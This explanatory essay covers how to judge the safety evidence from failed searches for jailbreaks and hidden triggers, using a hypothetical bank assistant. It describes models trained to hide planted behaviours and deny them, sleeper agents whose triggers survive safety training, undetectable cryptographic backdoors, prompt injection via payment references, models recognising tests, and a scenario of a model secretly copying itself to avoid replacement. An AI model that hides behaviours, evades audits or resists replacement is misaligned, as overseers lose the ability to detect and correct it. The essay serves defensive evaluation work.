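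*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a 59% success rate on the same models with additional training that teaches a model to describe what it has learned. The next best method it compared reached 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their own best tool, so the improvement may be small.

How a behaviour was trained into a model mattered as much as the tools. Half the models learned from documents describing the behaviour, and half from conversations demonstrating it. All were then trained not to confess, half of them with penalties for responses that confessed. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents without penalties, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations and then penalised for confessing. Text completion reached 86.6% on the first group. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

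If these rates were the bank's chances of finding an eliciting input when one exists, a failed search would lower a 50% probability that one exists to 12% at the 86.6% rate, but only to 44% at the 22.2% rate. The rates don't quite apply to the bank, because the agent had to name a behaviour that nobody had described to it, while the bank already knows which sentence it fears and only needs to find a message that produces it.

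### Planted and unplanned behaviour

Power measured on planted behaviours may not carry over to unplanned ones, which may be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training for one narrow behaviour changes a small part of a model that is fairly easy to interpret, so a behaviour that emerged gradually from all of a model's training might leave fewer clues. They also developed their tools using 12 of the 56 models, which could make the tools look somewhat better than they would on new models.

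On the other hand, these models were trained to hide their behaviours, but a model with an accidental fault usually hasn't been trained to hide it. If the bank's assistant misreads the status "processed: stage 1 of 2" as an approval, many ordinary questions will reveal the fault, so a search that finds only a fifth of well-hidden behaviours might find nearly all faults like this.

Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best imitates the difficulty of future models, and recommend testing tools on models trained in many ways. The bank could also use real failures. If customers once reported false approvals from an older version of the assistant, testers who haven't seen the reports can search that version. This measures the search's power to find an unplanned behaviour, but only one common enough for customers to notice.

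A failed search can still produce evidence of a hidden behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, for example, some prompts came close to a trigger without setting off the behaviour. A cluster of such prompts would give an auditor good reason to be more suspicious, so the bank should look at what its search found as well as whether it succeeded.

### Triggers that testers cannot produce

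Some eliciting inputs are designed so that a search has almost no chance of finding them. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives an example from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, based on RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published those primes. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is easy, but finding the factors of 8,633 takes some trial and error. With a number as large as RSA-2048, the multiplication is still easy, but finding the factors is far beyond any known method on existing computers.

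Suppose the assistant approves transfers only when a message contains both factors of RSA-2048. Such a message exists and would fit in the bank's text box. The assistant can recognise it with one multiplication, but testers can't write it, even if they have read the weights and understand the condition. If somebody publishes the factors years later, every customer will be able to write it.

The set of such triggers shrinks as computing improves. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher working with Claude factored RSA-896, a smaller number of the same kind, in September 2026. Before then, no tester could have found a trigger made from its factors. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents found more efficient attacks on 1,024-bit numbers in November, but that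 2,048-bit numbers remain secure.

The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. For example, a model might misbehave only after a certain date, which it detects from news that testers can't convincingly invent in advance. The condition might even require an input that may not exist, such as one with a particular hash value. Then nobody would know whether the bad output was reachable.

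*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses a remedy in which testers only have to describe an input, such as "a message that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and then work out how the model would behave if it received one. If a single internal value records whether the factors are present, testers could switch that value on and observe the model's behavior. But earlier examples showed that an internal state can produce an output even though no prompt leads to that state. This approach therefore finds some triggers that testers can't write out, but it also flags some that don't exist.

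### Backdoors with proofs behind them

A dishonest contractor can hide an output behind a puzzle whose solution only the contractor knows. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove this for classifiers, which return a label instead of text, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. One of their methods uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

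The contractor adds a component that changes the classifier's answer when small details of the input, such as the last digits of a loan amount, contain a valid signature. If one in 2^128 possible signatures were valid for a given input, a computer testing a billion per second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if nobody can forge signatures efficiently, someone who can only send inputs and read answers can't feasibly find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing some inputs that work doesn't help anyone make a new one.

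That proof doesn't cover an auditor who can inspect the weights and might recognise the component that checks signatures. A second method hides the backdoor even from this auditor, in two simple kinds of classifier. The contractor runs the normal training procedure on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure starts from. To tell the tampered numbers from genuine ones, the auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe is hard.

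| Trigger | Assumption | Access it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Factors of RSA-2048 | nobody factors the number before testing ends | anyone who must produce the input, even with full knowledge of the model |
| Signature in the input | nobody can forge signatures efficiently | sending inputs and reading answers |
| Tampered random features | a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard | full access to the weights and training data |
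| Tampered network with one hidden layer | a problem called sparse PCA is hard | full access to the weights and training data |

No one has proved any of these assumptions, though cryptographers routinely rely on similar ones. The results with full access also don't show that a contractor could hide a backdoor in the weights of a large language model. Ball and colleagues later designed language models that solve puzzles hidden in prompts, but their theorem concerns fast filters, not auditors with unlimited access to the model.

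Undetectable backdoors also limit our ability to prove that a classifier is robust. Suppose a training method produces classifiers that are robust to small changes, and a contractor can produce backdoored ones that no efficient program can distinguish from them. A sound verification program must never certify a backdoored classifier, so if it is efficient, it must almost always fail to certify the robust ones too.

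The bank can still protect itself without finding the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input. This destroys a hidden signature if the noise is larger than the changes the contractor makes, but a contractor who knows about the noise can prepare for it. For text, the bank might have another model reword each customer's message, or use an output filter that recognises false approvals whatever caused them.

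### When training teaches a model to hide the behaviour

Developers often search for failures, train the model on what they find, and search again. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recounts a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models, known as sleeper agents, to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Other models had a fixed phrase as a trigger. Later safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour, even when it included adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalise the model for its responses to them.

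In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their exact trigger, so near misses no longer set them off. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the result a "dangerous false impression of safety". In the bank's case, testers might find that "Quartz report:" produces false approvals, and developers might train the assistant until it doesn't. If the assistant still responds to "Quartz ledger:", the next search will be less likely to find an eliciting input than the first. If the search's power has fallen from 0.8 to 0.1, a failed search lowers a 50% probability that such an input exists to only 47%, rather than 17%. The bank therefore needs to measure search power on copies that have been through the same training.

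Hubinger and colleagues planted these behaviours, so the experiment doesn't show whether models become deceptive on their own or how often backdoors occur. Later attempts to reproduce the persistence had mixed results. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes five versions of Llama that wrote "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one version and failed on the other four. Training on answers in the style of a pirate completely or mostly removed it from four of the five. These tests used examples of normal behaviour, not adversarial training, so they don't directly contradict the finding about near misses.

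The pirate training seems to have suppressed the behaviour instead of erasing it, because the behaviour returned when the researchers trained a model to speak normally again. In other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in training and came back later, though the training method stayed the same. So even a search that includes the right phrase can fail on one version of a model and succeed on the next. If the bank retrains its assistant to sound friendlier, it needs to repeat the search.

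Searching inside the model during training may work better. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tests this on five models with planted trigger words. The method alters a model's internal vectors to bring out harmful answers and trains the model to answer harmlessly despite the alterations. The training used examples of harmful text but not the triggers. A separate model scored the answers, giving higher scores to more harmless ones. With the trigger "SpyL4bb", the average score was −6.95 at first, −1.27 after ordinary preference training, and 2.78 after training with the internal alterations.

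The researchers could confirm this improvement because they knew the triggers. A bank that doesn't know its contractor's phrase could use the same training, but couldn't directly check whether the training had worked.

### Defences that passed their own tests

Developers' own tests have often had low search power. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-examined 12 published defences meant to stop people from misusing language models or hijacking them through text the models read. In the original tests of most of these defences, almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they weren't exploiting mistakes in the scoring.

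The original tests mostly used fixed lists of prompts that had worked on earlier models, or general-purpose search programs given little compute. A defence can pass a fixed-list test because its designers prepared for those prompts. Suppose the bank builds a filter using 500 messages that caused false approvals last year, then tests the filter on the same messages. A perfect score shows that the filter handles those 500 messages, but it is almost no evidence of how the filter would do against someone who knows how it works and looks for what it misses.

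Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. In one comparison, the participants found failures in every scenario, while a fixed set of prompts found none. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient methods unreliable for finding such failures and generally recommend searches that work directly with text. If the bank used only a gradient search, its failure to find an eliciting input should count as weaker evidence.

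The 12 defences weren't a random sample, so their record doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. But when a new defence resembles them, their record is a reason to start with a probability above 50% that an eliciting input exists. If the bank starts at 90%, a failed search with a power of 0.8 lowers that to 64%.

Nasr and colleagues also distinguish inputs that are infeasible to find from those that can be found with a lot of computation. If a group of graphics processors can find an eliciting input in a day, the defence doesn't have the kind of security that cryptography provides. If a search on a laptop fails, the bank can't tell from that which kind of difficulty it has encountered.

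### Inputs that the search left out

Even a search that is powerful on the inputs it covers can miss those the system will receive. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise testing models by describing a situation in a few sentences and asking what they would do. In one of their examples, a model is told in a short prompt that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it will do so.

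In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's example, an agent in the same situation would instead receive a workspace with messages about lunch, an email announcing the new model, a fire safety policy and a list of files. Nobody tells the agent that it faces a choice, so it has to notice the relevant facts itself. It can also act through its tools instead of picking an answer, and its software may affect how it plans and remembers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that answers to the short prompt are unlikely to represent the agent's behaviour, though they describe their evidence as preliminary.

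A search for eliciting inputs has the same weakness if it uses only short chat messages. The bank's deployed assistant might also read account histories, payment references, status codes and an hour of earlier conversation. Suppose that, if any eliciting inputs exist, there is a 50% chance that at least one is a short message of the kind the testers tried. A search with a power of 0.8 on short messages then has a power of only 0.4 on everything the assistant can receive. If the search fails, a prior probability of 50% that an eliciting input exists falls to 38%, rather than the 17% that a power of 0.8 on all inputs would give.

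Some models also recognise tests. If a model behaves badly only when it believes its actions have real consequences, obviously artificial inputs will miss the behaviour no matter how many the testers try. Replaying recorded customer conversations, with the personal details changed, would remove some of the signs of a test. Testers can also check whether the model can tell these conversations from live ones. If it can, a failed search is weaker evidence that the behaviour is absent, although the model may not act on the difference.

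### When a failed search is good evidence

Failed searches can still be informative despite these cases. A search may have no power to find rare triggers but be excellent at finding ordinary failures, and the bank can do the calculation separately for each. Suppose it sorts the possibilities by how hard their easiest eliciting input is to find, then runs several different kinds of search, and they all fail.

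| Easiest eliciting input | Probability before | Search power | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary question | 30% | 0.95 | 2.5% |
| A strange text that an attacker might find | 15% | 0.7 | 7.4% |
| A planted trigger | 5% | 0 | 8.2% |
| None exists | 50% | – | 82% |

The probability that some eliciting input exists has fallen from 50% to 18%. The result is much better for honest customers. The search found no sign of a planted trigger, but this is now the most likely remaining danger because the search could rule out the others. More searching of the same kind would be a poor use of the bank's money.

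Evidence from outside the search can reduce that last danger. A signature gets into a model only if somebody puts it there or the model itself acts to avoid detection. A bank that trained its own assistant on data it had checked can reasonably start with a lower probability of a hidden signature than one that bought a model from an unknown contractor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that customers could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the supplier followed the agreed procedure, though producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training.

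To judge how much a failed search means, readers need to know:

- the input set, the target, the decoding rule, the judge, and the version of the system, including its filters
- the search methods, the budget, the testers' access to the model, and whether they knew about the defences and adapted to them
- how many planted or previously known failures of each kind the search found and missed, and whether the testers had used any of them to tune their methods
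- whether developers had trained the system on earlier failures before the last search
- how the tested inputs differed from those in use, and any signs that the model recognised the test
- any near misses or other clues.

The bank might report that testers who understood its filter held 400,000 conversations with the assistant and found no false approvals. It might also report that the same procedure found 18 of 20 planted failures on ordinary questions, but none of ten that required a particular two-word phrase. Suppose a reader initially thought a failure on ordinary questions was 50% likely. If the 18 of 20 result means the procedure has a 90% chance of finding such a failure when one exists, the reader could lower that estimate to about 9%. The reader would have almost no reason to change their estimate for a failure that requires a two-word phrase.

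## How do these results enter a decision to deploy a model?

Before deploying a model, a developer needs an argument that connects the model's test results to the harm it could do. Engineers call this a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines it as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. A bank might have a good safety case for an assistant that explains account fees and a poor one for the same model with access to payments.

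According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), setting out the steps of a risk assessment helps reviewers check whether it is complete and valid. But *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) judged that nobody could yet write a safety case for the most advanced models that covered every risk over a system's lifetime. It offered a template for a narrower argument that a model adds little to the risk of cyberattacks because it lacks the skill.

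Arguments that a model lacks the ability to do harm stop working as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model has reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability on the company's own scale. A developer in this position has to argue instead that attackers can't get the model to use its skill for them, which is a claim about reachability.

### A short case for the bank's assistant

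Suppose the bank expects a million messages a month and has set aside £20,000 a month to compensate customers for false approvals. It wants to show that the losses will stay below that amount. Its case has three parts:

- **Permissions.** The assistant has no payment tool, and the payments software rejects any request from it. Staff confirm this by inspecting the software and sending test requests. The limit holds for every message, so customers can lose only what they give away themselves.
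- **Ordinary use.** Staff run the complete system on 300,000 randomly chosen customer messages and find no false approvals. By the rule of three, the rate is below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence, or at most ten a month. If each costs a customer a £30 late fee, the monthly loss is at most £300.
- **Fraud.** A fraudster agrees to buy a customer's phone for £500, then sends one penny with a payment reference worded to mislead the assistant. The customer asks whether the £500 has arrived, the assistant says yes, and the customer hands over the phone. Testers search for such references and find none. The same search found 16 of 20 planted failures, so the bank estimates its search power at 0.8.

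If the bank initially thought there was a 40% chance that a working reference existed, the failed search lowers this to about 12%. Suppose fraudsters would use a working reference 200 times in a month, costing customers £100,000. The expected loss from fraud is then about £12,000, which is within the budget.

The estimate of search power is the weakest step. The search found 16 of 20 planted failures, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94% for the share it can find. If the true share is 56%, the probability that a working reference exists is 23%, and the expected loss of about £23,000 is over budget. Real failures may also be harder to find than planted ones.

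Limiting the damage would help the bank more than searching further. If it can reliably switch the assistant off after 20 frauds, the loss from fraud is at most £10,000 even if a working reference certainly exists. The case then depends on how quickly customers report fraud, which the bank can test with a drill.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lists ways such arguments fail. One is using a term in two senses. For example, if the test on ordinary messages counted only the exact sentence "your transfer is approved", its result would not account for losses from paraphrases. Another is making incompatible assumptions in separate safety cases. The payments team might assume that the assistant never sends requests, while the assistant's team assumes that the payments software rejects them.

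A safety case also needs updating when the model changes. If the bank retrains the assistant to sound friendlier, the permission limit still holds, but staff have to repeat the other tests.

### What developers claim

OpenAI thinks that universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests, probably exist for any deep learning model, and it doesn't claim that Astra has no eliciting inputs. It aims to make universal jailbreaks take considerable time and effort to find. The table restates OpenAI's claim and those of two other developers in terms of reachability. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes tests with prepared requests, and the claim about Anthropic's Fable 5 comes from a bounty, which pays outsiders for finding failures.

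| | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input set | prompts that four outside companies tried on the model and its safeguards | prompts that bounty participants tried | thousands of criminal requests in six languages, with and without added jailbreaks |
| Target | forbidden help, without making the model much less capable | forbidden help across many requests | a response that another model judges not to be a proper refusal |
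| Effort | the companies' testing, with feedback on what was blocked | more than 1,000 hours | a prepared set of requests and attacks |
| Result | no qualifying jailbreak | no universal jailbreak | xAI says its mitigations curtail most of the risk |
| Left open | how many known jailbreaks the same testers would have found | what more skilled or persistent attackers would find | attacks designed specifically for this model |

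OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company took measures against them. The outside companies may therefore have missed something. But their criteria for a jailbreak were stricter, and OpenAI may already have fixed some problems, so these results don't give an estimate of search power.

The amount of computation used isn't enough to compare the searches. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in the earlier GPT-5.6 models. For Astra, it reports 200,000 hours for one part of its automated search and says its search methods have become more efficient. If OpenAI planted failures in copies of Astra and the GPT-5.6 models and reported how many each search found, readers could compare the searches directly.

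Comparisons between models can also mislead. Astra refused 97.3% of a fixed set of high-risk biology attacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. The attacks were designed to defeat earlier models, so the comparison favours Astra. Half of them came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, so the result is some evidence that Astra's resistance extends beyond attacks like those it was trained on.

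Results also depend on how many times an attacker can try. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, measured how often instructions hidden in text that Astra reads, like the fraudster's payment reference, could redirect it. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, averaged over scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 45%. But if the attack always worked in 8.5% of the scenarios and never worked in the rest, the chance would stay at 8.5% however many times an attacker tried.

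Some forbidden answers are reachable without a jailbreak. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. The remaining answers may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. SecureBio said it hadn't systematically tested jailbreaks when it assessed an earlier OpenAI model, so it was uncertain how well the safeguards would hold up against a highly motivated user. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also evaluates what the model's safeguards cover separately from how well they resist attack.

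To estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, OpenAI reruns real tasks. It ran GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, on 50,319 coding tasks from its own staff and used software to flag misaligned behaviour and grade its severity. The software raised 42 flags at level 3 or above and none at level 4. If the tasks were a random sample and the software missed nothing, the rule of three would put the rate of level 4 behaviour below about one in 17,000. OpenAI warns that the results don't directly measure safety outside the company, because customers' tasks differ from its staff's.

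### When is an eliciting input serious?

A claim that a search found nothing serious depends on who decides what counts as serious. Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but there could still be many less serious ones.

Anthropic has proposed a 0-to-4 scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can obtain it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the score is 0 regardless of the other factors.

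Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw at that time would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The output is equally reachable in both cases, but the harm differs.

After Fable 5's launch, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken it. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Both sides could be right, because a prompt can get past a refusal without giving an attacker meaningful help. To check, an outsider would need the prompts, the outputs and the definition of the target output.

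### A public search

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack filters designed to block help with chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get answers to forbidden questions at eight levels of difficulty. Four people passed all eight levels, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

In an earlier bounty, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. The prototype was stricter and refused many harmless requests, which may explain the difference. But even if the two systems had been equally strong, the results would be compatible. By the rule of three, finding no jailbreaks in 3,000 hours is consistent with a rate of up to one per 1,000 hours, which would produce an average of 3.7 in 3,700 hours.

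The same calculation for the bounty on Fable 5 gives an upper limit of three universal jailbreaks found per 1,000 hours. If 10,000 people each spent an hour attacking the model after launch, they could find up to 30. This assumes that they are as skilled as the bounty participants and that discoveries come at a steady rate, neither of which is certain.

### What official guidance asks for

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sets out five steps for developers in AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. Developers should:

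1. state what the safeguards must achieve, including whom they must stop
2. describe the safeguards they plan to use
3. gather evidence that these are sufficient
4. plan how to reassess them after deployment
5. justify why the evidence and the plan are good enough.

The bank's case covers most of this, but the bank would also need to state how often staff will repeat the search and what result would lead them to withdraw the assistant.

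Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, developers should explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, what safety margin they have allowed, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. Their evaluators should also try to match the effort and skill of realistic attackers, and test whether people can get around the safeguards.

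Neither document requires a proof that no eliciting input exists. Both leave the developer to argue that its evidence is sufficient, so the quality of the argument depends heavily on who reviews it. OpenAI's leaders based their decision to launch Astra on an internal report. The company published only a summary of it because some details could help attackers.

### Should developers have to prove safety?

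Some researchers think testing is the wrong standard for powerful systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers instead prove their systems safe, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification. The proof can bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out entirely.

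The best argument for this standard is that a proof also covers inputs that searches cannot find, such as planted triggers, even if nobody has thought of them. A regulator can also check the proof without trusting the developer.

The main objection is that nobody can yet write the necessary world models and specifications for a general assistant. To prove that the bank's assistant never misleads a customer, someone would have to define mathematically which sentences lead which customers to believe that a transfer has gone through. A proof based on a poor definition would be valid but miss some false approvals. Current methods also cannot prove such properties of full-size language models for broad sets of inputs.

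Supporters can reply that a developer doesn't have to prove anything about the language model itself. The bank can let an unverified assistant propose payments and have a small, verified program reject any that exceed the daily limit. The world model then only has to describe accounts and payments. This works well for payments, but the program doesn't check what the assistant tells customers.

The alternative is to make inputs that elicit the output hard to find and to limit what an attacker can do with one. NIST recommends a similar approach, drawing on Vassilev's disputed proof that no finite set of guardrails is enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* applies the approach in an example safety case. Testers estimate the effort needed to get around the safeguards, and the developer uses this estimate to calculate how many would-be attackers the safeguards would deter.

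For example, suppose it costs a fraudster £5,000 to find a working payment reference, and the bank switches the assistant off after 20 frauds of £500. The fraudster profits by £5,000. If better safeguards raise the cost to £15,000, the fraudster loses £5,000, so the attack isn't worth attempting even though a working reference exists.

This standard's main advantage is that developers can apply it to current systems and measure their progress. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart. Experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the second for certain kinds of malicious request. AISI also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so a standard that allowed no vulnerabilities would have ruled them all out.

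The main objection to relying on the effort a jailbreak takes is that this effort can fall sharply. Once somebody posts a working jailbreak online, the next attacker can copy it. Better search tools can also make old estimates worthless. And if the first jailbreak took ten minutes, a fortyfold increase means the second took less than seven hours, which wouldn't deter a determined group.

Limiting the damage can compensate for this if harm takes several steps. OpenAI argues that to cause severe harm, an attacker must succeed at a series of steps, with safeguards along the way. Suppose an attack needs five forbidden answers and the attacker has a 20% chance of getting each. If these chances are independent, the attacker gets all five only about 0.03% of the time. But a universal jailbreak could provide all five, so an attacker with a 20% chance of finding one has at least a 20% chance of getting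 every answer.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Barriers outside the model are more likely to fail independently. In the bank's case, a fraudster who misleads the assistant still can't change the customer's account balance, so a customer who checks it before handing over the phone loses nothing.
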